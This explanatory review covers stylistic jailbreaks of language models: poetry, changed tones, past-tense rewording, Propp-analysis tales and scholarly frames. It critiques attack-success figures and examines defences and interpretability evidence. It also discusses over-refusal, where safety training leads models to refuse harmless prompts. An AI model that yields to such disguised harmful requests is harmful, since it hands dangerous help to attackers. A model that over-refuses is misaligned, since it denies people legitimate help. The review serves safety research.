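*Versificação Adversarial em Português como Operador de Jailbreak em LLMs* (Queiroz, 2026) quotes the team telling WIRED that it withheld the harmful poems because they are too dangerous to share and probably easier to write than people think. This is reasonable for requests about weapons, but outsiders can't check whether the poems kept the meaning of the original requests or how explicit their final instructions were. The caption of one results table calls them the "top 20" poems, so the team may have written more and kept the successful ones. Pierucci told DW that the researchers wrote the first 20 themselves and the rest with AI, which suggests otherwise. Giving independent auditors controlled access to the poems, as MLCommons does for its attacks, would settle such questions without a public release.

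The automated experiment is easier to check because the original prompts are public, anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, and the lab has now published a version of the instructions.

The study's text doesn't match its tables in several places. The text gives the Claude models an ASR of 45–55% on the hand-written poems, but the table has 45%, 35% and 10%. The error probably comes from the row for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 45% of answers are unsafe and 55% safe. The introduction puts the largest increase at three times instead of 18. The text lists eight poems on weapons and three on loss of control, but the table has seven and four. The introduction to the revised version still has the word "placeholder" where the names of two judges should be.

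These errors are signs of haste, and they make it harder to trust details that outsiders can't verify, but they don't undermine the main results. The figures for the 25 models and for the 20 poems both average 62%, as they should, and the provider averages on automated verse agree with the figures for individual models. Where the text and the tables disagree, the tables are the safer source.

### Repeat tests and other languages

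In 2025 Queiroz noted that the finding had not yet been independently replicated. The closest repeat since then came from Icaro Lab itself. In the main part of their study, Sorokoletova and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, which wasn't among the original 25 models, using the AILuminate prompts, verse written by DeepSeek-R1 and three model judges. The attack success rate was 10.44% in prose and 46.92% in verse. People also checked all the answers, whereas in the original study they had checked a sample of 600.

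This makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke of the models chosen or of a few bad labels. But a repeat by the same lab with the same method has the same faults, including the long poems and the lack of a prose control. The lab's next large test, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), covers 31 models but uses five other styles and no verse, so it extends the poetry study without replicating it.

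None of the 25 models originally tested is among the leading models of late 2026. The study is good evidence about safety training in 2025 but much weaker evidence about how current models respond to poems, especially now that developers know about the attack.

There is little evidence from other languages. The automated verse was all in English, and Bisconti and colleagues don't report results for the Italian poems separately. In essays about Portuguese, Queiroz asks whether Brazilian forms such as *cordel*, *repente* and rap would work better than English verse, and whether models have weaker safeguards in Portuguese because their training included fewer safety examples in it. The essays contain no experiment, and both questions remain open. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) reports ASRs of 94% to 100% on three models for prompts in Classical Chinese, Latin and Sanskrit, but a program that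 searches for effective attacks produced those prompts, so the results are weak evidence about verse.

### How developers and the press responded

Before publication, the team warned all the companies whose models they had tested. According to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025), only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings. Meta declined to comment to the press. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, said the company takes a layered approach to safety and was updating its filters to detect harmful intent in artistic content.

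In May 2026, Anthropic spokeswoman Paruul Maheshwary made a similar argument about layered safeguards. She told the New York Times that Claude combines model training with further guardrails and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". The Irish Times republished the article as *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026).

This argument has some merit, because a company can watch for suspicious activity across many messages and ban accounts, and a test of single answers can't measure that. But the study used the providers' default settings, so any filter that was active by default could have stopped the answers. The argument also doesn't apply to open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without the developer's filters or monitoring. As reported, neither company's reply disputes the measurements. Google's promise to improve its filters is more useful, though a filter that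 recognises harmful poems may still miss other styles. Piercosma Bisconti told the New York Times that poetry is "just one example" of a rewriting that works.

The press covered the study widely but not always accurately. Bertuzzi reported on the day of publication that the hand-written poems worked about 90% of the time, which is close to the rate for the worst-performing providers, but the average was 62%. The New York Times article says 31 systems were tested, which is the number in the lab's later benchmark. The poetry study tested 25. Critics also reacted strongly, and Queiroz cites one blog post whose title dismisses the paper as "chatbot-made marketing 'science'". The errors in the paper's text make that reaction understandable, but it is too harsh for the automated experiment, which has a clear baseline and a large effect.

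### Whether verse is a "universal" jailbreak

If "universal" in the study's title means that the attack works for every kind of harmful request, the word is roughly right, since the average attack success rate (ASR) rose substantially in every hazard category.

The evidence is against another possible meaning, that the attack works on every model. The attack success rate rose for 24 of the 25 models, but for GPT-5 nano it rose only from 0.82% to 1.47%, which would gain an attacker almost nothing. If the 1,200 AILuminate prompts count as one domain, automated verse passes FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak on only two models, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Mistral's Magistral Medium. It succeeds on more than half of the prompts for 12 models.

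Rewriting harmful requests as verse would have been more fairly described as "widely effective." Several developers had evidently found safeguards that held up well against automated verse in 2025, so the weakness is avoidable. But those safeguards didn't fully carry over to other styles. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), from the same lab, disguised requests as stories and reported an average attack success rate of 47.5% for Anthropic's models, compared with 30% on the hand-written poems.

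## Other tones, genres and scholarly tasks

Training models to recognise harmful requests in verse would not be a sufficient response to the poetry study, because prose can vary in many ways too. The smallest change is in tone, where the user asks for the same thing but sounds polite, curious or frightened.

### Changes of tone

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested eleven tones on 512 harmful prompts from three public datasets, including 200 from HarmBench. The tones were angry, curious, desperate, fearful, flattering, compassionate, passive-aggressive, polite, sad, scolding and threatening. They made two versions of each prompt in each tone. One placed the original request inside a fixed template of, for example, flattery or pleading, and the other was a full rewrite by GPT-4.1. Sixteen models, most small or already old, answered the prompts in a single turn, and GPT-4.1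 judged the answers.

The abstract reports that a change of tone raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 57 percentage points. The largest increase was for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model whose ASR rose from 7.0% on the original HarmBench prompts to 64.5% on the full rewritings. Across the sixteen models, the average ASR was 10.4% on the original prompts, 19.8% with templates and 36.1% with full rewritings. Templates keep the incriminating words of the original, while full rewritings can replace them, so the higher ASR for full rewritings fits Golchin and Wetter's finding that models react to those words.

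These averages overstate what a single tone can do. Panda and Rai also give a rate for each tone, and the most successful on HarmBench were curiosity (13.8%), fear (13.2%) and compassion (12.2%). The other eight tones did worse than the original wording, and threats, scolding and passive aggression all stayed below 3%. Since no tone exceeded 13.8%, the eleven rates can't average 36.1%. The results by model probably count a request as a success if any of its eleven versions worked. Panda and Rai don't state this outright, but they describe the rises as showing that "at least one linguistic style" gets past the safeguards.

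If so, the study compared one attempt in the original wording with eleven attempts in other tones. Some of the rise would come from the extra attempts, and eleven neutral paraphrases might have produced part of it. The result still matters for security, because a real user can also try eleven times, and different tones evidently succeed on different requests. But it is weak evidence that a fearful or polite tone makes a model much more compliant.

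As a control, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite the toned prompts in a neutral tone, and the HarmBench average fell from 36.1% to 11.0%, almost back to the original level. They call this causal evidence that tone drives much of the effect. Their results on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in the wild, make that doubtful. The neutral versions there averaged 5.7%, far below the originals' 32.1%, so GPT-4.1 probably removed the existing jailbreak along with the tone. They also don't say whether they gave the neutral versions as many attempts as the toned ones.

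The rewritings changed more than the tone. In the paper's example, the fearful version attributes the crime to someone else, so the user sounds like a worried bystander.

The abstract describes the weakness as "scaling-resistant", meaning that larger models have it too. Llama 3.3 70B supports this, with an attack success rate of 63.0% on the rewritten HarmBench prompts. In the Qwen2.5 family, however, the rate fell from 74.0% for the smallest model to 7.0% for the largest.

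### The past tense

An earlier study, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), found a bigger effect from an even simpler change. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. With up to 20 rewrites per request, the ASR on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%. A single attempt gave 57%, so repetition explains only part of the rise. The future tense worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o. The gap was wider on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 53% for the past tense and 5% for the future.

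Rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past changes the request slightly, since a historian might ask that question. This attack worked best when general knowledge was enough to answer and sometimes failed when the user wanted something very specific.

The models in this study are now long out of date, but its comparison with an older attack is still instructive. The older attack used machine-optimised strings, which were developed on another model and took a lot of computing. They had an ASR of 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense attack was new and took only a change of grammar, yet it had an ASR of 65% on GPT-4o with the same judge.

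Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the ASR on requests outside the training set fell from 74% to 0%, but the model refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the ASR was 24% and over-refusal was 6%. Developers can therefore block a style once someone has found it, but the model will then refuse more harmless requests.

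### Tales with a task attached

In January 2026 Icaro Lab, the group behind the poetry study, followed it with *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*. The team wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories by hand, each with a harmful procedure hidden in the plot. Each prompt contains a story and an instruction to analyse it by the method of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who divided folktales into 31 recurring functions, such as the villain's harmful act or the hero's receipt of a magical object. A thorough analysis of the relevant part of the plot would explain the procedure.

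The team tested the 25 models from the poetry study and added Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 71.3% of the tales, and 20 of the 26 had an ASR above 50%. Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout had the highest ASR, 94%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 33%. GPT-5 nano, which had given no unsafe answers to the 20 hand-written poems, had an ASR of 38% on the tales. The poems and tales contain different requests, but a change this large suggests that GPT-5 nano is much less resistant to tales than to poems.

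The team predicted that the tales would succeed more often than the same requests in plain or fictional prose, but the paper reports no results for either. The 71.3% is therefore the success rate of the complete prompt, and how much the story contributed is unknown. For the same reason, the tales' higher success rate than the poems' 62% doesn't establish that tales are the stronger attack.

The stories also already contain part of the harmful procedure, so some answers may mostly repeat what the user supplied, which is less serious than teaching the user something new. A judge would have to compare each answer with its prompt to tell the two apart, and the paper doesn't describe doing this.

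The paper is careless in some of the same ways as the poetry study. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate is 35% in the text but 33% in the table. Several tables are captioned as covering only the "top ten" prompts, which would make 71.3% a selected best case. This is probably a labelling mistake, because two Qwen models answering ten prompts each would produce a rate that is a multiple of 5%, but the table gives 91.2%, which fits 73 unsafe answers out of 80.

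When models refused, they usually turned down the whole analysis or answered very briefly, and they rarely pointed out the harmful content. The paper suggests that general caution may explain these refusals better than recognition of the danger. A model that refuses out of general caution might also refuse a student's harmless exercise on Propp, so such a test also needs harmless stories.

### Five scholarly frames

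Galisai and colleagues automated the method in the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* of April 2026. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite AILuminate prompts and put the results into five frames:

- a cyberpunk tale to analyse by Propp's method;
- a text in dense bureaucratic language to translate into clearer terms;
- a fragmented text whose hidden meaning the model has to interpret;
- a theological dispute in archaic language that the model has to resolve;
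- a stream-of-consciousness memoir whose narrator the model has to psychoanalyse.

Across 31 models, the attack success rate was 3.84% on the original prompts. On the rewritten prompts, it ranged from 36.8% for the stream of consciousness frame to 64.7% for the theology frame.

PC Gamer's interview with the team, *AI is 10 to 20 times more likely to help you build*, based its headline on these figures. The actual ratios range from 9.6 to 16.8 and, like the poetry study's "up to 18 times", depend heavily on a low baseline. Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, told the magazine that models may do well on the original prompts partly because developers have trained on public datasets.

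The rates also vary widely between models. This selection includes at least one model from each of the 12 developers in the results.

| Developer | Model | ASR, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.7 | 29.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
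| Qwen | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 41.1% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% |
| ByteDance | Seed 1.6 | 66.4% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 72.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 77.2% |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large | 79.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% |

Twenty-one of the 31 models gave unsafe answers to more than half of the rewritten prompts. Anthropic's models did best as a group, but even their average rose by 14 points. Moonshot AI's models had the largest rise, 72.5 points.

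The most direct comparison with verse is on Claude Haiku 4.5, which both studies tested with automatically rewritten AILuminate prompts. It gave unsafe answers to 0.60% of the verse prompts and 25.5% of the scholarly ones. Differences in how the studies judged answers may explain some of this gap, but are unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. A developer that tested Haiku only on automated verse would have concluded that stylistic attacks were no longer a problem.

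The harm the answers could do is less certain. The paper includes none of them, and PC Gamer notes that it is unclear how accurate or usable they were. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the attacks, was one of the three judges and was one of the models tested. DeepSeek-R1 had similar roles in the poetry study.

### What the frames test besides style

Each of these prompts gives the model a scholarly task, and the harmful information appears in the finished work. Galisai and colleagues designed the tasks so that completing one would produce much the same output, such as a set of instructions, as answering a direct question. The benchmark therefore combines unfamiliar language with a concealed aim and a respectable reason to write at length. The earlier paper on tales acknowledges a similar mixture in its discussion, although it describes narrative as "the sole manipulation" when explaining its method.

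Two more sets of prompts would help separate these effects. One would keep the theological or bureaucratic language but end in a plain question, and the other would attach the scholarly exercise to a request in ordinary words. The benchmark has neither, so even the differences between frames are hard to interpret. In the theology frame, the model has to finish with a practical protocol, while in the stream-of-consciousness frame it has to work out what the narrator will do and how. The gap of nearly 28 points between them may come mostly from this difference in task rather than from the style of the texts.

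Prose with no metre or rhyme also had a high success rate on most of these models, so verse is clearly not the only form that works. But not every change of style works. Most single tones had little effect in Panda and Rai's study, and most of the varied prompts that Scale AI's red-teamers wrote in 2024 failed. The attacks with the largest effects also replaced the incriminating vocabulary, moved the request into another setting or gave the model a different job. A test suite that adds only a few polite or anxious versions of its prompts would probably miss most of the problem.

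### How many prompts each model answered

Galisai and colleagues list 7,047 items in the benchmark but don't state how many each model received. All 1,200 public AILuminate prompts, each in its original wording and in five frames, would make 7,200 prompts. The listed total is close to that, so it probably counts prompts, not answers.

The detailed results allow an estimate of the number of rewritten prompts per model. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 2.2% for violent crimes fits one unsafe answer out of 46. Repeating this for all 15 hazard columns gives about 690 rewritten prompts for most models, or roughly a tenth of the benchmark. A few models seem to have fewer valid answers, perhaps 450 for Seed 2.0 Mini and 500 for Gemma 4 31B. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the prompts for each model, or whether every model received the same ones.

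For a model with an ASR of about 50%, the usual 95% margin of error on 690 answers is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 690) ≈ 0.037,

or just under four percentage points either way. The 1.2-point difference between Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Flash is therefore meaningless, while the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and either of them is far too large to be chance. Results for one model in one frame would rest on only about 140 answers and have a margin of around eight points.

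The unequal numbers probably also explain why the paper gives two overall rates for the rewritten prompts, 55.75% and 55.14%. The higher rate is the plain average of the 31 model rates. The lower one fits pooling all the answers, which gives less weight to models with missing answers, several of which had high rates. Subtracting the 3.84% baseline from each rate gives the paper's two gaps, 51.9 and 51.3 points. The choice of rate doesn't affect the conclusion, but a reader comparing the benchmark with another study should know which one they are using.

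The list of models tested omits MiniMax M2.7, which appears in the results, and includes GPT-5.4 Nano, which does not.

### Public prompts and newer models

Prandi told PC Gamer that the team contacted developers about the weaknesses and received no response, so it "decided to make them respond" by releasing the dataset. The magazine reports that the public release contains 3,600 prompts. Outsiders can now check whether the rewritten prompts keep their original aims, which they can't do with the hand-written poems or tales, but attackers can also read the prompts.

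Inspect Evals' *AHB*, an entry in the UK AI Security Institute's register of evaluations, explains how to run the benchmark but gives no scores. Web searches in early December 2026 found no results for models released since April, so the published figures cover the models of early 2026. A newer model might score well on the public prompts only because its developer trained it on these five frames. To find out whether the model had become better at recognising harmful aims, testers would need a frame that the developer hadn't seen.

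## Why a change of style can defeat a refusal

The usual explanation for these results comes from an earlier paper, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models to refuse.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* describes two ways that safety training can fail. One is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read many kinds of text, but its safety training covers far fewer, so there are inputs it can follow but has never learnt to refuse. The other is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing a text plausibly, as well as for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict.

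Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests. To test mismatched generalisation, they wrote the requests in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them, compared with 3% in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the code, and 91% of its replies were neither a clear refusal nor an answer. To test competing objectives, they told GPT-4 not to use the usual wording of a refusal, and it gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests. It gave none when the prompt instead encouraged apologies and disclaimers.

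If mismatched generalisation is the cause, training against one kind of attack should stop that kind and leave others working. That prediction could fail, so the explanation does more than say of any odd prompt that works that safety training didn't cover it. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play, refused every role-play attack in the study, and even a harmless question put in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded. The past-tense experiment fits the first half of the prediction, because training on refusals of past-tense requests was enough to block that style.

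*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this weakness as overfitting, in which a model learns the patterns in its limited safety data instead of a general rule. It also hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination. Wei and colleagues had already found that their best combination worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, far more than any of its techniques alone.

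Poems seem to depend mainly on mismatched generalisation. According to *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, verse is common in pretraining text but rare in safety training. The tales add a competing objective, because the model also has a respectable literary analysis to complete. Galisai and colleagues designed each of their five scholarly frames to exploit both weaknesses, using strange language for mismatched generalisation and a demanding task for competing objectives. By the same reasoning, the past tense mostly exploits mismatched generalisation, while a frightened or compassionate tone also adds a competing objective by giving the model someone to help.

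This sorting is plausible but rough. According to the paper on tales, each weakness probably plays a part in both poems and tales. Developers also don't publish their safety training data, so outsiders can't check how much verse it contains.

### What attention patterns reveal about verse

A model might also fail to refuse a harmful poem because it doesn't detect that the text is a poem. Sorokoletova and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by examining the internals of Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off. When a language model generates a token (a word or part of a word), it uses numerical weights, called attention, to control how much each earlier token contributes to the next step.

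The team recorded the model's attention while it wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer, and summarized it as 72 numbers per prompt. Each number is the attention that one of four groups of layers gave to one of six kinds of token in the prompt, during one of three stages of the answer. The six kinds were figurative language, harmful content, scene-setting, technical terms, grammatical words and punctuation. The team then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these numbers.

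A probe distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes that predicted whether the answer would be safe were only 67.3% accurate for prose and 65.8% for verse, compared with about 50% for guessing. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak doesn't depend on a failure to recognise poetry, and that processing literary form is largely separate from detecting harm.

The first conclusion is probably right, but the 98.5% is less impressive than it looks because attention to punctuation and grammatical words contributed most to the prediction, and the poems were more than three times as long as the prose. A program that counted line breaks might have predicted as accurately. The experiment shows that verse changes the model's attention, but it doesn't establish that the model has identified a poem.

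The second conclusion is less well supported. A model has usually begun to refuse or comply within 50 tokens, and a person reading those tokens could often tell which. If the probes could not detect the difference, the 72 numbers must leave out a lot of information. The team acknowledges that averaging loses detail and that refusal may depend on parts of the model other than attention.

Almost all requests in verse are harmless, so recognising a poem gives a model little reason to refuse. To refuse only the harmful ones, the model has to work out what the metaphors stand for, identify that meaning as harmful and then act on it.

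The same paper has more direct evidence about which features of a poem matter. The team took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, removed poetic devices from the poems and added them to the prose. On average, changing one device altered about 16% of the safety labels. Adding rhyme, for example, turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases the rhyme had forced the writer to replace an incriminating word with a synonym. Moving the harmful vocabulary from the prose into the poems consistently changed the outcome, while substituting moderately neutral words did not.

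Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the jailbreak to accumulated oddities of style combined with the loss of incriminating words. Their evidence for the effect of word choice is stronger than their evidence for the effect of style. A 16% change is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels would change after a trivial edit that kept the style. The vocabulary result also agrees with what Golchin and Wetter found in prose, using other models and a different method.

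### Registering harm and refusing are separate steps

Attention is only one part of a model. At every token, each layer also holds a long list of numbers, its internal state. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, averaged these states over many harmful requests and many harmless ones, and subtracted:

harm direction = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests.

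The further a new prompt's state lies along this direction, the more strongly the model represents the request as harmful. The team measured this at the end of the user's request. They also computed a refusal direction from refused and accepted requests, at a slightly later position, after the markers that close the user's turn.

One experiment tested whether the harm and refusal directions have different effects by asking the model, after each harmless request, whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered no. Pushing its internal state along the harm direction changed the answer to yes, but pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or refuse a request it represents as harmless.

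Different jailbreaks interfere with different steps. Zhao and colleagues found that machine-optimised strings and fixed templates mainly weakened the refusal signal, often leaving the harm reading high, while persuasive rewriting sometimes lowered the harm reading. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B. A persona prompt lowered the refusal reading, an automated rewording attack lowered the harm reading, and hiding the request in program code lowered both.

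Rewording and persuasion are the closest of these to a change of style, so verse probably works much the same way, by keeping the model from detecting that the request is harmful. Neither study tested verse, though.

The "harm" direction could partly represent criminal vocabulary, because both studies took their harmful examples from AdvBench, whose prompts are full of incriminating phrases. But Zhao and colleagues found low harm readings for harmless questions that contain alarming words and that models wrongly refuse, so the reading reflects more than vocabulary. Some of the drop in harm readings when a request is reworded may still come from the missing words.

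Chua and colleagues also took readings over the first 32 tokens of each answer. For the persona and rewording attacks, both readings rose again to about the level of openly harmful requests, but by then the model had begun to comply. This is a good reason to check answers as well as prompts. Repairing the refusal itself may be harder. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) found in five models that rewording jailbreaks suppress features that refusal depends on, and that restoring any one of them rarely brings the refusal back.

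In January 2026, the paper on tales proposed comparing attention under poems and tales with attention under plain requests that have the same malicious aim. Sorokoletova and colleagues have since done this for verse but not for tales. The paper also suggests that one attack works on many models because neural networks may converge on similar internal structures, whatever their training, and so share the same weaknesses. If so, a defence found in one model might transfer to others.

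That idea is speculative, and the poetry results count somewhat against it. Automated verse raised the attack success rate (ASR) far less for Anthropic's models than for DeepSeek's, which points to differences in safety work more than to a flaw that all models share. A more promising proposal in the later paper is to look for a direction that corresponds to "poetic processing", weaken it and see whether the jailbreak stops working. This would test whether that processing causes the jailbreak to work, whereas the probes showed only correlations.

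### Whether smaller models refuse more

If a model has to decode a poem before it can answer, a less capable model might be safer. In the poetry study, GPT-5 nano gave unsafe answers to none of the 20 hand-written poems, GPT-5 mini to one (5%) and GPT-5 to two (10%). Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to recover the harmful request from the metaphors, or may refuse out of caution when an input is unusual.

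Twenty poems are too few to establish that GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano differ in vulnerability. If the two models were equally vulnerable and had two failures between them, both failures would be GPT-5's about a quarter of the time by chance.

The 1,200 automated verse prompts are much better evidence. ASR rose with model size, from 1.47% to 3.73% to 6.14%, or roughly 18, 45 and 74 unsafe answers. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the smallest model and the largest. On the original prose, GPT-5 mini did worst, so ASR rose steadily with size only in verse.

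But this pattern doesn't hold in general. Of OpenAI's two open-weight models, the smaller had an ASR of 23.26% on automated verse and the larger 8.94%. Qwen3-32B did worse than the larger Qwen3-Max, and Google's three Gemini 2.5 models were within two points of each other. Bisconti and colleagues write that the Claude and Grok families follow a similar pattern, but in their table for the hand-written poems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the larger Claude Opus 4.1, and Grok 4 Fast did worse than Grok 4.

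Other attacks show no consistent effect of size either. On the tales, small models averaged 66.4%, medium ones 72.3% and large ones 71.8%. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models against five families of attack and found no statistically significant relation between size and robustness. This is weak evidence of no relation, because with seven models only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

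Poor comprehension explains the GPT-5 family's results slightly better than caution does. GPT-5 nano produced harmful answers to the tales much more often than to the poems, so it doesn't refuse everything that looks literary. The tales also state much of the harmful procedure outright, which leaves less to decode. But the three models may have had different safety training.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by reading the safe answers. A model that misunderstood the baker's poem would write about cakes, while a cautious one would decline. They could then give the same models harmless poems to see whether the cautious ones refuse those too. The difference matters because protection that depends on misunderstanding will disappear as small models improve, as it did for Base64 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

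### Defences and their cost in over-refusal

Chua and colleagues' comparison of training methods is useful because it measures both attacks and over-refusal on the same two small models. Two of the attacks, persuasive rewriting and nested fiction (placing the request in a story within a story), resemble stylistic ones. Over-refusal is tested with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

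| Added training | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR, persuasion | ASR, nested fiction | Harmless prompts refused | Qwen 2.5 7B: ASR, persuasion | ASR, nested fiction | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 24.5% | 10.9% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 9.1% |
| Examples of refusals | 3.7% | 9.0% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 4.0% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 39.7% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
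| Circuit breakers | 3.5% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 48.3% | 64.7% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| HARC | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Circuit breakers and RepBend both alter the internal states that harmful requests produce. RepBend's low attack success rate on Qwen has no practical value, because the model also refused every harmless prompt.

Training on ordinary refusal examples worked well against persuasion but more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts. It also made both models more vulnerable to requests hidden in program code, with Llama's ASR rising from 35.0% to 45.5%. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, because the training carried over to persuasion but not to code.

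HARC trains a model so that its harm and refusal readings rise together. For a harmful request with a harm reading h and a refusal reading r, both measured on a scale from −1 to 1, the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r),

where m is a target level. The penalty is zero only if both readings reach the target. For harmless requests, the training penalises any reading above zero. It applies the same rule to the beginning of the answer, to catch requests that didn't register as harmful at first. HARC used the same training data as the plain refusal examples, so its lower over-refusal probably comes from the method and not from better data.

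HARC has the best balance in the table, but Chua and colleagues invented it and didn't test it on verse or against attackers who know how it works. Code attacks still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. Anyone who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples, which makes it a poor safeguard for open-weight models.

There is little evidence for training on varied rewrites, the obvious response to stylistic attacks. It worked in the past-tense experiment, but it increased over-refusal, and the experiment covered only one style. None of these studies trained a model on several styles and then tested it on one it hadn't seen, which would show whether the training generalizes.

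Another approach is to teach a model the reasons for refusing. Constitutional AI does this to some extent through its written principles, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did best on automated verse, which is encouraging, but both companies use several safeguards at once, so it's unclear how much teaching the reasons contributed. Chua and colleagues did not include this kind of training in their comparison.

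The evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps a model refuse is mixed. Moonshot AI offers Kimi K2 with and without reasoning. The two versions had similar attack success rates on plain prose, but on automated verse the rate was 39.04% with reasoning and 64.72% without. On the 20 hand-written poems, both had a rate of 75%. On the tales, the reasoning version did worse, at 85% against 71%, though with only 40 tales that gap could be chance. Reasoning may help a model recognize a harmful request behind a metaphor, but it may also help the model complete the literary analysis it was asked for. The two versions also had different training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the differences.

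A separate classifier only labels messages and doesn't have to be helpful, so competing objectives should affect it less. But it can still fail to recognise an unfamiliar style, and Wei and colleagues warned that a filter less capable than the main model may be unable to interpret what it is checking.

Zhao and colleagues' results support that warning. They tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on persuasive prompts that had already jailbroken one of three models. It flagged 0%, 6.8% and 17.8% of them as harmful, depending on the model. Latent Guard, their detector based on each model's own harm reading, flagged 41.6%, 65.0% and 75.0%. Llama Guard also wrongly flagged 16% to 50% of the harmless prompts that the models had refused, compared with 0% to 22% for Latent Guard. These prompts were unusually hard cases, so the rates in ordinary use would be lower. But on Qwen2 7B, Latent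 Guard caught 53.5% of the template attacks, while Llama Guard caught 91.4%.

Newer guard models can have few false alarms. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a 4% false-alarm rate on XSTest for its classifier. That figure doesn't show how many disguised requests the classifier would catch.

Filters on answers should be less sensitive to style than filters on prompts, because an answer has to be reasonably clear to be usable. Icaro Lab's published instructions for its automated verse even include a request for answers that don't rhyme. However, none of these studies measured how many poetic jailbreaks a good filter on answers would stop. A filter that waits for the whole answer also delays every reply.

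A developer can also rewrite each prompt in neutral language before the model sees it. Panda and Rai had some success with this but didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a paraphrasing defence appeared to make Mistral 7B more vulnerable. Reminding the model of its safety duties in the prompt worked best of the four defences in that study. Both findings are provisional because they come from small samples and only two models.

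### Evidence that a model tracks intent

Galisai and colleagues argue that a refusal should be based on understanding the user's aim, not on recognising familiar wording. A low attack success rate on poems doesn't show this understanding, since a model that has only learnt to refuse suspicious verse would score just as well. A model's results can differ greatly between styles, as Claude Haiku 4.5's do between verse and scholarly prose.

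Better evidence would come from harmful and harmless requests in the same unfamiliar style. A simple measure is

discrimination = share of harmful requests that get no harmful help − share of harmless requests refused.

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or helps with everything. On the nested-fiction and XSTest figures for Qwen, the untouched model scores 27 points, RepBend about zero and HARC 96. But XSTest consists of plain questions, so these scores don't show how the models would respond to harmless fiction. A fair test would pair each harmful story with a harmless one of similar length, vocabulary and structure.

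A model that tracks intent should keep a high discrimination score in styles that its developer never used in training, whereas one that has only learnt more styles should score high in those and fall sharply in a new one. The test needs several new styles, since a single one may resemble a style the model already knows.

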